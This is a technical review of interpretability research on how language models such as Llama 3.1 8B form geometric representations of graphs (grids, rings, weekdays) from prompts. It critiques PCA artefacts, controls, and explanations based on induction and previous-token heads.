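Of these measures, energy most easily gives a good score to the wrong geometry. The flattened hexagon puts B on top of F and C on top of E, but its energy ratio is the same as the regular hexagon's, which is the lowest possible for this ring. The two clusters also score better than the true ring when the ring is measured in all its dimensions. Distance correlation separates these cases clearly, but it isn't zero for the wrong order. Exchanging B and E still gives 0.33, partly because the two words are still opposite each other.

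Procrustes error is the strictest measure, and the experimenter has to choose its target carefully. The ring in all its dimensions has an error of 0.25 against the flat hexagon only because the hexagon leaves out a weaker second plane, which holds a quarter of the ring's variance. The ring's error against the full shape that the theory predicts would be 0.

An experimenter can also compare each principal component with the eigenvector the theory predicts. Park and colleagues prove that if representations minimise Dirichlet energy while keeping a minimum spread in several directions, their leading principal components are the smoothest non-constant patterns on the graph. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the first two components and these patterns was about 0.95 for the square grid, 0.94 and 0.93 for the ring, and about 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice. They used layer 10 for the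 ring, because the ring was visible there, and the last layer for the other two graphs.

A ring's two leading eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues, so the measured axes can be rotated relative to the predicted ones. Even a perfect circle scores only 0.71 on each component if its axes are turned by 45°. Storan and colleagues avoid this by rotating the measured plane onto the predicted one before calculating a cosine for each month. However, the cosine does not depend on how far a month lies from the centre, so a dented circle can still score well.

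Higher components can show structure that a single plot misses. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich discovered that the celestial objects appeared to form a sphere. Under the symmetry theory, a sphere should come with finer waves in further dimensions, and Storan and colleagues found the predicted sequence in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine was 0.92 for the sphere and 0.73 for the next set of waves, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when the objects were shuffled.

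Scores of this kind don't show that the model uses the geometry. Lepori and colleagues found that open-weight models often encoded a grid from the prompt but failed at simple tasks that required it.

### Waves and arches that PCA produces anyway

PCA's tendency to turn smooth data into waves extends even to a path in which every step is random, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed. They took 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and plotted the path along its principal components. Component $k$ was a cosine that completes $k$ half-cycles between start and finish, as their calculation predicts. Its share of the variance is

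$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

or about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Purely random steps therefore produce a picture that looks low-dimensional and orderly.

Plotting the second component against the first gives an arch, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta-1$ is the equation of a parabola. Other pairs of components trace Lissajous curves, the looping paths of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Karkada and colleagues predict Lissajous curves for the years and find them in Wikipedia embeddings, but the components of a random walk would give plots that look much the same.

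This problem also affects circles. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note in passing that the idealised matrix in their proof exactly describes a closed walk, one that returns to its starting point. On a closed walk the waves come in equal pairs, so twelve random steps from January through the year and back would also give a rough circle.

Statisticians call the arch a horseshoe, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. David Kendall came across it in 1970 while trying to order archaeological finds. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* explains the bend. If we knew every distance along a line exactly, classical multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA, would return a straight line. The line bends when the measure is accurate only for nearby items, so that all distant pairs look about equally far apart. An exponential kernel has this effect because it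 is close to zero for every distant pair.

The "phantom oscillations" that Dyer and Kording discuss can even come from a single signal. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but at slightly different times. For a small shift $\tau_i$, the response of neuron $i$ is approximately

$$y_i(t)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

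where $a_i$ is the strength of its response. The shifts introduce the signal's slope $z'(t)$ as a second pattern, and PCA reports it as a separate component. The components look like Fourier waves although the neurons share one signal.

These artefacts weaken the evidence from the shape more than the evidence from the order. PCA doesn't receive the order of the words, so it can put them in calendar order, or in a new order that an experimenter has chosen, only if their vectors contain that order. But an arch or circle shows little more than that neighbours are similar, so evidence for exact symmetry has to come from the finer predictions about spacing and eigenvalues.

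### Controls

Shuffling the labels shows what score a measure would give by chance, including any agreement that comes from rotating one shape to fit another. Shuffling works poorly for very small sets. Of the 720 orders of six words, 12 give the same ring, so even a perfect hexagon can't have a $p$-value below 1/60, or about 0.017. For the seven days of the week the limit is 1/360, and for the twelve months it is too small to matter.

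If the experimenter searched for the best layer or plane, they need to repeat the search on the shuffled data. For the sky, Storan and colleagues searched for the most sphere-like three-dimensional space within the first four components. They repeated this search for every shuffle, so the average cosine of 0.12 already includes the advantage of searching.

Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal the PCA artefacts, because it destroys the smooth order that produces them. To test for these artefacts, the experimenter can generate random vectors in which neighbours are as similar as in the real data and run the same analysis. If the same arch appears, the arch in the real data is evidence only that neighbours are similar. To test for structure created by averaging, the experimenter can give each word an unrelated random vector, add a share of the preceding word's vector at each occurrence, and average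 over the same 50-token window.

An untrained network with the same design and inputs shows how much of the geometry comes from the architecture or tokenization. For a prompt experiment, the closest equivalent is to measure the same words without the prompt, a baseline that Lepori and colleagues include.

Repeating the experiment with other words and other random starting points helps guard against results that are due to chance. With only one assignment of words to positions, "apple" and "orange" may happen to be neighbours, and the similarity they already had would then count as a success. Lepori and colleagues averaged their measures for a five-by-five grid over 50 assignments. Experiments that train a network from scratch also need several random starting points, because Fu and colleagues found that the starting point could change which waves the models learned.

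A shape may also fail to appear because there is too little text. The embeddings from the four astronomy books matched the sky with an average cosine of only 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Storan and colleagues assumed that the symmetry was exact and simulated 1,000 sets of counts from books of the same total length. The real books scored higher than about 93% of the simulations, so their low score is not evidence against the symmetry. By the same simulation, matching the language model's 0.92 would take about 32 to 64 times as much text.

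## Changing the structure through the prompt

Park and colleagues change the structure through the prompt in their graph tracing task. The model reads a sequence of words in which neighbours on a hidden graph appear side by side, then must name a neighbour of the last word. Neuroscientists have run a similar test on people, who watched pictures in an order generated by a hidden graph. Brain scans then showed a representation of the graph in and around the hippocampus.

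### Words on a grid and a ring

The main grid has four rows of four everyday words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "opera", in random positions. The prompt lists the words visited on a random walk through the grid, where each step goes to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. The ring has ten words, and its prompt instead lists random pairs of neighbours one after another. A third graph is a honeycomb of 30 words.

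Park and colleagues plotted Llama 3.1 8B's averaged activations for the grid words after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens, on the first two principal components at layer 26. The points came to form a recognisable grid as the prompt grew. The ring also became clearer between 100 and 400 tokens.

Because the words are placed at random, their prior meanings can't systematically match the hidden graph. The illustrated ring is a good check on this because its ten words are all fruits and vegetables. "Apple" and "orange" lie close together at layer 6, as their meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they are almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring.

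### Energy first, then accuracy

Park and colleagues score the predictions by adding up the probabilities that Llama gives to all the correct neighbours. If the graph contains the chain apple–car–bird–water and the last word is "car", they add the probabilities of "apple" and "bird". A model that had learned only which 16 words occur, and gave each the same probability, would score about 0.2 on the grid.

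As the prompt grows, the Dirichlet energy falls and reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to climb steeply. The same happened in the four other models the researchers tried (Llama 3.2 1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2). They take this as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions.

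The fact that the energy falls before accuracy rises is weaker evidence than it seems. A single process could produce both changes at different times, because a faint trace of a word's neighbours is enough to lower the energy, whereas accuracy stays low until the right neighbours outweigh every other word in the vocabulary. Part of the early fall in energy may also come from the averaging. Until the prompt reaches 50 tokens, each extra token adds more activations to the averages, which reduces noise and can pull all the words closer together, whether or not they are neighbours.

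Copying is the simplest explanation for the accuracy. If "car" has already appeared in a walk, the word that followed it then is a correct answer now. Park and colleagues calculated how well a perfect copier would do. If each of $n$ words is equally likely at every position, the chance that a given word has appeared in a prompt of length $l$ is

$$p = 1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

They also calculated a version in which the copier needs to see the word twice. For a ring of 50 words and a prompt of 100 words, the first curve gives 0.87 and the second gives 0.60. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve on this ring or on a grid of 25 words, rising slowly at first and then suddenly faster. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, it was generally below both curves.

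These results rule out a copier that works perfectly after one or two sightings, but not one that becomes reliable only after many. The formula also treats the words as independent draws, although a random walk tends to return to places it has just left. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) use a better baseline for their own grid prompts, counting how often, in the actual walks, the current word has already appeared with another word after it. They treat the resulting curve as showing when copying becomes possible, not as a limit on what a model could learn.

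Llama's accuracy turns upwards later in the prompt on larger graphs. For grids of $m$ by $m$ words, the prompt length at which this happens grows as a power of $m$. A copier would also need longer prompts for larger graphs. The first copying curve reaches 0.5 after 17 words when the graph has 25 words, and after 35 when it has 50. The growth would favour one explanation over the other only if the power differed from what copying predicts.

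### Why low energy gives a picture of the graph

Park and colleagues propose that the model performs something like energy minimisation as it reads, so the energy falls as the prompt gets longer. They support this with their theorem that the leading principal components of a low-energy arrangement are the smoothest non-constant patterns on the graph.

Any set of word vectors can be split into patterns over the words, each with its own strength. If $u_k$ is the $k$-th pattern and $\sigma_k$ its strength, the total energy is

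$$E(H)=\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,E(u_k)$$

The theorem sets a different minimum value for each of several strengths, which rules out a collapse to one point. Minimising the energy reduces every strength to its minimum and makes the lowest-energy pattern the strongest. That pattern has the same value for every word and an energy of zero. The next two strongest are the smoothest patterns that vary across the graph. Centring removes the constant pattern, so these two become the first two principal components.

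On a ring, the two patterns are the sine and cosine that complete one cycle, the same waves that the co-occurrence theory predicts. On a four-by-four grid, each pattern is half a cosine wave, one along the rows and the other along the columns. The four columns lie at 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap is about 1.4 times as wide as the outer two.

Park and colleagues found that Llama's grid was wider in the middle and narrower at the edges. They attribute this to word frequency, since a random walk visits the four central words most. In a long walk, each central word makes up about 8.3% of the prompt and each corner word about 4.2%. But their theorem predicts a wide middle even if every word is equally common. Frequency may still contribute, and an experimenter could test this by adjusting the walk to visit all the words equally often.

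The theorem applies to any low-energy arrangement, whatever process produced it, so it doesn't show that Llama minimises anything. The formal hypothesis is only that the energy falls as the prompt grows, and the energy would also fall if each word's vector took on a little of the previous word's vector. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues for a copying explanation of this kind.

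The researchers also suggest percolation as a loose analogy for why the change is sudden. In this model from physics, links appear one by one between separate points until, at a critical number of links, most of the points join into one large cluster. If the links seen so far leave the graph in pieces, the lowest-energy patterns show only which piece each word belongs to, so PCA gives no useful picture until the pieces join. The researchers say that testing the analogy would need a much wider range of graph sizes.

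A more basic problem with percolation as an explanation for the grid is that the links a single walk has crossed always form one connected piece, so large separate pieces never join up. Percolation is more plausible for the ring prompts, where each pair can come from anywhere on the ring.

### Two weeks at once

Llama already has a strong circular order for the days of the week, which makes them a harder test than unrelated words. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a new ring, linking days that aren't adjacent in the calendar, and listed random pairs of neighbours from it in the prompt. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

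The predictions changed more completely. At the start of the prompt they followed the calendar, but this tendency weakened quickly at first and then slowly. With enough pairs, Llama predicted neighbours on the new ring instead. The first two components alone would not have revealed the new geometry, even though the model's answers had switched. The learned week accounted for more of the variance, but the amount of variance was a poor guide to which order the predictions followed.

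Training and the prompt thus seem to have contributed separate structures to the same vectors. The old circle can remain even when the prompt has added a new structure, so an experimenter testing a symmetry explanation this way needs to look for the new structure throughout the representation before concluding that the prompt didn't change the geometry.

The neat separation is partly due to the method, since PCA always returns orthogonal components. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) mixed walks on a ring and a grid over the same 16 words and found both structures in orthogonal subspaces, and the same caution applies to that result.

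Llama's learned representation of the week could produce a second ring by itself. If the weekdays have translation symmetry, their next pair of waves goes round twice per week, at 103° per day, and puts Monday between Thursday and Friday. A new ring that linked every day to the days three places before and after it would match this pattern before Llama had read any pairs. This is the only one of the 23 possible rings that don't link calendar neighbours to have this problem, so it is easy to avoid.

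Park and colleagues also calculated the energy of the new ring separately for the first two components and for the next two, and found that it fell in the third and fourth as the prompt grew. This makes the result more convincing, because a ring left over from training wouldn't depend on how many shuffled pairs the model had read.

### What the grid and the ring can test

A grid lacks the translation symmetry of a ring, because moving every word one column to the right pushes the last column off the edge. It can be rotated or reflected, but words in the corners have two neighbours, words along the sides have three and words in the centre have four. The grid and honeycomb experiments therefore test whether representations follow the neighbour structure of the data. Of the graphs Park and colleagues used, only the ring has the translation symmetry that the explanation for the months requires.

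Comparing the ring with the grid doesn't isolate the effect of that symmetry, because the ring prompts also use pairs of words while the grid prompts use walks. In a walk, words two steps apart on the graph often appear two tokens apart, so the prompt also contains information about words that aren't neighbors. In a list of pairs, the second word of one pair doesn't help predict the first word of the next. Word frequencies differ too, since the ten words on the ring are equally common and those on the grid are not.

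Later experiments fill some of the gaps. Lepori and colleagues included lines, and *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) included a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join. The table compares the designs. Each word's frequency follows from its number of links.

| Graph | Experiment | Prompt | Translation symmetry | Share of the prompt per word |
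|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | Park and colleagues | Walk | No | 4.2% to 8.3% |
| Ring of 10 | Park and colleagues | Pairs | Yes | 10% |
| Line of 16 | Lepori and colleagues | Pairs | No | 3.3% at the ends, 6.7% elsewhere |
| Ring of 16 | Kowalyshyn and colleagues | Walk | Yes | 6.25% |
| 4×4 torus | Matsutani and colleagues | Walk | Yes | 6.25% |

The torus and the grid are the best pair for studying symmetry. Both have 16 words, and Matsutani and colleagues generated walks of 48 to 80 words on each. The torus adds eight links that join opposite edges of the grid. These links give it translation symmetry in two directions, but they also even out the word frequencies and give every word four neighbours.

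The theory predicts two equally strong leading components for the grid, one for the rows and one for the columns. For the torus it predicts four equally strong ones, because the rows and the columns each close into a ring, and describing a ring takes both a sine and a cosine.

Matsutani and colleagues allowed for this by using two dimensions for the grid and four for the torus, but they tested whether a linear readout could learn to identify neighbouring words from the vectors. It did clearly better than chance on both graphs. Because they trained the readout on the correct links, its success shows that the vectors encode the graph, but not that the graph dominates their arrangement or that the four leading components are equally strong.

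None of these designs breaks the symmetry of a ring while keeping the same words as neighbours. With a prompt made of pairs, an experimenter could do this simply by drawing one link of a ten-word ring half as often as the others, then check whether the circle becomes the lopsided loop that the co-occurrence theory predicts. The experiment would also need a control with the same word frequencies but different links, because the two words on the weaker link would each make up 7.9% of the prompt instead of 10%.

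### Other models and other kinds of context

The basic result has been reproduced in several models. Lepori and colleagues found it in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B, though in some combinations of model and graph the structure formed early and then degraded. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, by jackransome, also reproduced it in Llama 3.1 8B. The ring's location is less consistent. Park and colleagues chose a different layer for it in each of their additional models, and in Llama 3.2 1B it appeared in the second and third components.

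A prompt can also move the model's vectors without removing the graph structure. Matsutani and colleagues asked models to name the word two steps to the right of another, a task that Lepori and colleagues had found difficult for models. Including up to 32 solved examples in the prompt, each with its own walk and its own placement of words, raised accuracy in nine models from seven families. In the Qwen3 models that the researchers studied most closely, the examples barely changed the energy or how well a readout could recover the graph. But they shifted the vectors in a direction almost at right angles to the subspace that encoded the graph, and they changed that subspace too. A readout trained on vectors from prompts with the examples failed on vectors from prompts without them. An experimenter who measures every prompt along the same fixed axes could mistake these changes for a loss of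 structure.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how the type of prompt affects the geometry of activations in Gemma 2 27B. It measures the path that the activations take from one token to the next. The angle between successive steps is zero on a straight path, and "straightening" is how much the average angle falls from the first layer to a later one.

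On a six-by-six grid, short test walks were straighter in layers 15 to 25 when they came late in a long prompt than when they came near the start. The model also gave higher scores to correct neighbours. Across five prompt lengths, the correlation between straightening and those scores was 0.99, but we can't conclude much about the relationship from five points.

Straightening is probably another sign of the same grid. If the words' vectors were all equally long and at right angles to one another, a random walk on this grid would turn by an average of about 138° at each step. If the vectors formed a flat, regular grid, the average would be about 97°. The path should therefore become straighter as the map forms.

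Hosseini and colleagues then made copying harder. They assigned four words to each position of a hidden four-by-four grid and picked one at random whenever the walk reached that position. They also withheld some of the word pairs the grid allowed. When these unseen pairs came up in the test, Gemma still favoured the correct words, though less strongly than for pairs it had seen, and the path still became straighter. Copying the word that followed last time can't alone explain these results.

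However, this version loses the advantage of random placement, because the four words in each group belong to one category, such as animals, foods or household objects. A model that has read one animal followed by a food could guess that another animal may come before another food. Gemma generalised beyond the pairs in the prompt, but much of that generalisation may have relied on its existing knowledge of categories.

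The same change didn't appear in every kind of prompt. In question-and-answer prompts, such as those asking for a country's capital, the path through the repeated "A:" formatting became steadily straighter with more examples, but the path through the answers showed no significant change. In riddles, the path through the answers became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the model uses different mechanisms to continue a sequence and to work out an answer. They tested only Gemma 2 and didn't intervene on the activations, so the experiment can't show whether a straighter path helps the model predict.

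Park and colleagues changed the first two principal components of the last word's activation to match those of another word on the graph. On the ring, Llama's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. On the grid, the figures were 57% and 17%. Changing a third component as well raised the success rates to 77% on the ring and 68% on the grid. The components in which the graph is visible therefore affect the predictions, but they don't contain everything the model uses.

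## Tracing how the prompt's structure reaches the representations

The arrangement of Llama's representations changes when the hidden graph changes, but this could have different causes. The model may have inferred the graph and arranged its representations to match. Alternatively, some part of the network may copy a little of each word's representation into the next word's, so that averages over many positions happen to resemble a map of the graph. Both explanations predict the same grid and ring. They make different predictions for other prompts, such as one with a filler word between neighbours, and have different implications for circles learned in training, so the test is incomplete until we know which explanation is correct.

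The attention heads are the place to look because they are the only components of such a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

### A grid from one copying step

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Andy Arditi's post in the 2026 blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, explains both the predictions and the geometry with two well-known kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the previous word to the representation at each position. If the walk goes from "apple" to "bird", the representation of "bird" contains a trace of "apple". When "apple" comes up again, induction heads attend to the positions with that trace, including this "bird", and make "bird" a more likely prediction. Every word that followed "apple" in the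 walk is its neighbour on the graph, so the prediction is correct.

On this account, the geometry is a side effect of the first step, because averaging then blends each word's vector with those of its neighbours.

Arditi checked whether this is enough by giving each of the 16 words on the grid a random vector of 4,096 numbers. PCA of these vectors shows a shapeless cloud. Arditi then mixed in the neighbours once:

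$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. After this single step, the first two principal components showed a clear grid.

Mixing works because averaging over neighbours preserves smooth patterns and cancels rough ones. On a ring of $n$ words, it multiplies the wave that goes round $k$ times by $1+\cos(360^\circ k/n)$. With ten words, the slowest waves grow by a factor of 1.81 and the next by 1.31, while the wave that alternates from word to word vanishes, so the first two components' share of the variance rises from 22% to 60%. On the four-by-four grid, the same calculation gives a rise from 13% to 37%. Mixing also pulls in the grid's corners, leaving the top and bottom rows 80% as wide as the middle ones, so it is another possible reason for the narrow edges of Llama's grid.

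The ring prompts should give a weaker effect because they list random pairs of neighbours, so the word before the first member of a pair is usually unrelated to it. This halves the mixing, so the first two components should hold 44% of the variance instead of 60%. A walk round the same ring should therefore give a clearer circle than the pairs did, which would be easy to check.

Llama's individual activations also seem to mix the current word with the previous one. When Arditi plotted individual activations instead of averages, those for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the average positions of the two words, and those for "math" after "egg" lay between the averages for "math" and "egg". The other pairs showed the same pattern. The single position of "math" on the map therefore comes from averaging its occurrences.

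### Removing the heads

To find the relevant heads, Arditi gave Llama 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens again. A previous-token head attends mostly to the position just before the current one. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's first appearance, 31 positions back. Arditi ranked all the heads by how much they attended to each of these positions, set the output of the top ones to zero, and ran the grid task again.

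| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 chosen at random | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Lost |

The contrast between the two groups of 32 heads is the best evidence for this account. Without the induction heads, Llama loses more than half its accuracy but keeps the grid, so a clear grid is not enough for good predictions. Without the previous-token heads, it loses both the accuracy and the grid, as expected if these heads supply the traces that the induction heads search for. Accuracy also stops improving with longer prompts, whereas it keeps improving, from a lower level, when only the induction heads are removed.

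Arditi's conference abstract goes further and calls the task performance "fully explained" by induction circuits. The results don't quite support that, because an accuracy of 0.40 is about twice what guessing among the 16 words would give, and it was still rising. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32, or another mechanism, may account for the rest. The judgement that the grid survived or disappeared also rests on plots, and a distance correlation for each condition would be more convincing.

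### What one copying step leaves out

The random-vector model adds the previous word's vector unchanged, which Arditi acknowledges is a simplification. Real heads first pass the vector through a matrix that can keep only part of its information and may change its direction.

Suppose the heads wrote the copied information into directions separate from the words' own vectors. The words on a grid fall into two sets, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and every neighbour of a black square is white. Words on black squares would then receive blends of words on white squares, and vice versa. The chessboard pattern would have the most variance, so the first component would split the words by colour instead of laying them out in order. Since Llama's first two components do show a grid, either the copied part must point at least partly in the same direction as the original vectors, or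 later layers must add something.

A bigger problem is that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of words. Something must build up as the model processes the prompt, because noise in the averages can't explain the whole delay. Park and colleagues average over the latest 50 tokens whether the prompt has 200 tokens or 1,400.

Arditi also tested only the four-by-four grid, where recalling which word followed which is enough to do well. In the prompts of Hosseini and colleagues, Gemma favoured correct pairs it had never seen, which simple recall can't explain. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, likewise question whether the basic induction mechanism extends to hierarchical sequences.

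### Repeated smoothing

In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a theory in which one process builds up along the prompt and another through the layers.

They assume that each position divides its attention among earlier occurrences of the same word, earlier occurrences of its graph neighbours, all words equally, and the first token of the prompt. As the prompt gets longer, these averages become steadier because they include more examples. The representations of a word's occurrences then approach a single vector that depends on the word, not its position, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the position. This could explain why the grid appears late.

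Each layer then repeats the mixing. Leaving aside the parts that are the same for every word, a layer turns the vector $z_x$ of word $x$ into

$$z'_x = \rho_A z_x + \rho_B\,\overline{z}_{N(x)}$$

where $\overline{z}_{N(x)}$ is a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors, and $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the shares of attention that go to the word itself and to its neighbours. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ under this averaging is multiplied by $\rho_A+\rho_B\lambda$ in every layer, so the smoothest patterns gain on the others each time. On a ring of ten words with equal shares, one layer reduces the second pair of waves to 72% of its original size relative to the first pair. Five layers reduce it to 20%.

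The theory also explains how the energy changes. Repeated smoothing makes the rough patterns fade while the smooth ones persist or grow, so the total energy falls without vanishing. Yang and colleagues found this in Llama, where the total energy decreased from layer to layer but the energy in the two smoothest patterns increased.

Yang and colleagues tested a further prediction by adding errors to the walk, giving each step a 1% chance of jumping to a random word instead of a neighbour. The error rate in the prompt stayed the same, but the errors in Llama's predictions gradually disappeared. They take this as confirmation, since random jumps should mostly add rough patterns that the smoothing removes. However, a copier that chose the most frequent follower of each word would do just as well, because a given neighbour follows a word at least 25% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for a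 given wrong word.

The theory assumes the attention pattern rather than deriving it from the model's weights. As a check, Yang and colleagues measured how much of Llama's attention goes to the same word, its neighbours or the first token, and found more than 72%. This total is hard to interpret because attention spread evenly over a walk on a four-by-four grid would already put about 28% on the same word and its neighbours, and attention to the first token does nothing to build the graph. The share that goes to neighbours alone would be a better test.

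Their definition of neighbour attention also covers induction heads, because these heads attend to words that are graph neighbours. Arditi's results suggest that induction heads contribute little to the grid, since it still appeared without the top 32. If the smoothing theory is right, previous-token heads probably do most of the mixing.

The same mixing would also connect the prompt experiments to the co-occurrence theory. Karkada and colleagues derive their waves from training statistics and say that a theory of how context changes representations is still missing. One possible extension is in-context matrix factorisation, in which the model computes vectors whose inner products match the co-occurrence statistics of the prompt. Mixing random vectors once on a ring comes close to this. The inner product is 1.5 for a word with itself, 1 for neighbours, 0.25 for words two steps apart and roughly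 0 for the rest. Any set of inner products that depends only on distance around the ring gives the same waves, so an experimenter would have to compare the waves' relative strengths to tell factorisation from copying.

### Deleting the grid's directions

Jack Ransome replied to Arditi that the geometry is part of how the model makes its predictions. To test whether Llama keeps its maps in a fixed place, Ransome first compared the planes of the first two principal components across ten runs. The planes were very similar when the words and their positions stayed the same, but barely related when the same words moved to new positions.

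As Ransome notes, neighbour mixing predicts this result, because the directions in which the grid appears depend on which words are neighbours. The result counts against the idea that the model writes each word's coordinates onto a general-purpose map. But it doesn't show that previous-token heads build the grid, because any process that builds it from the words' own vectors would give the same result.

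Ransome then combined the planes from the ten runs into a three-dimensional subspace and deleted it from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas deleting a random three-dimensional subspace barely changed accuracy (89.7%). Accuracy therefore depends on the subspace, but this control doesn't show that it depends on the subspace's grid shape. The representations of 16 words differ from one another in at most 15 directions, and deleting three of those also removes much of what distinguishes the words. A random three-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space barely overlaps with those directions. A fairer control would delete three of the other directions in which the 16 words differ.

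When Ransome removed 32 "copy heads", accuracy fell to 28%, and deleting the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to performance. However, Ransome misstates Arditi's result by saying that removing induction heads destroys both performance and geometry. Arditi found that the geometry remains when induction heads are removed but breaks down when previous-token heads are removed. Ransome's figures are close to Arditi's for previous-token heads, so Ransome may have removed those heads.

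*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) deletes a subspace in Llama 3.1 70B to test whether it is necessary, and isolates it to test whether it is sufficient. A follow-up could use the second test to show how much of the graph task the grid's directions can support without the rest of the activation.

### A grid and a ring in one prompt

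Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed their grid and ring walks in stretches of 100 tokens to distinguish copying from inference about the graph's structure. With equal amounts of each walk, they found two orthogonal structures in Llama's representations. They argue that a copying circuit would have produced a single blended representation instead, and conclude that Llama combines copying with inference.

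We can test this argument by calculating what one copying step would do to such a prompt. In an equal mixture, a word's predecessor is sometimes its neighbour on the grid and sometimes its neighbour on the ring, so its average vector takes on a blend of both sets of neighbours, as if the mixing used a single, averaged graph. If the ring order is random with respect to the grid, the calculation gives the grid's row and column patterns about 1.8 times the variance of an average pattern, and the ring's slowest waves about twice the average, so both structures stand out. They also lie almost at right angles, because two unrelated planes in 15 dimensions overlap by only about 13%.

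PCA can separate the two structures perfectly in some cases, though it might still blend them a little in others. In one example, 16 words sit on a ring, and a second ring links each word to the words three places away. Each word gets its own random vector plus a quarter of each of its four neighbours' vectors. The first ring then appears in the first two components, with 34% of the variance, and the second in the third and fourth, with 20%. A single round of local copying thus produces two complete rings in orthogonal subspaces, so finding two structures in such subspaces doesn't rule out copying.

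The energy results are also weaker than Kowalyshyn and colleagues suggest. They expected the normalised energy to fall as the ring became visible, but it rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens. The rise is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, so there is no clear evidence of a change. On their scale, 16 unrelated vectors would score 1.07, and one full step of neighbour mixing on a ring would score 0.40. The measured values correspond to each word taking on roughly a quarter to a third of its neighbours' average.

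Llama needed more text to learn the grid, which has 24 links, than the ring, which has 16. The researchers interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, but copying is also easier on a ring. A random walk returns to the word it left two steps earlier half the time on a ring and a third of the time on this grid, and whenever it returns, a copier already has a correct answer.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They took a grid prompt and a ring prompt ending in the same word, and replaced the last word's activation in one with its activation from the other. They then measured how far Llama's preference moved towards the graph that the new activation came from. It moved 60% of the way with the replacement at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. The late results are unsurprising, since only one layer follows layer 30, so the replaced activation almost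 determines the output.

In the later layers, the replacement shifted Llama's predictions towards links that had never appeared in the receiving prompt, but these links had appeared in the prompt that the activation came from. A 1,400-word walk crosses each link of the grid about 58 times, so the activation may just have carried over predictions that Llama had already copied from that prompt.

Their steering experiment is more informative because it uses one general direction instead of a complete activation. They subtracted the average activation for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts and added five times the difference to new ring prompts. Llama's preference moved 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2%, and one computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Llama's activations therefore contain a usable signal about which kind of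 graph the prompt came from. The signal had much less effect on specific links missing from the prompt, so it is probably not a complete map of the graph. It could also reflect other differences between the prompts, such as how often each word appears.

### Whether the model uses the map

When Park and colleagues moved the last word's activation to another word's place in the PCA plot, Llama often predicted that other word's neighbours. The effect was weaker on the honeycomb than on the grid or ring. Changing two principal components made the top prediction correct 30% of the time, compared with 7% without the change. They call the method "rather rudimentary" and claim only that the components have some causal role.

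Their experiment has the same difficulty as Ransome's deletion. The grid's directions are made from the words' vectors, so moving "apple" to the position of "sand" also makes its activation more like that of "sand". The induction heads may then look up what followed "sand". The prediction would change as observed even if no part of the model used the grid as a map.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert if it is present but plays no such role. In one behavioural test, their open-weight models had to continue a walk. When the walk was already part of the model's own reply, the models reliably named a valid next word. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to start a new reply, they struggled, although only a few formatting tokens came in between. The geometry was about equally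 good in both cases.

They also gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", and asked them to apply it. The models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so an inability to learn the rule can't explain all the failures. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations have little effect on later tasks.

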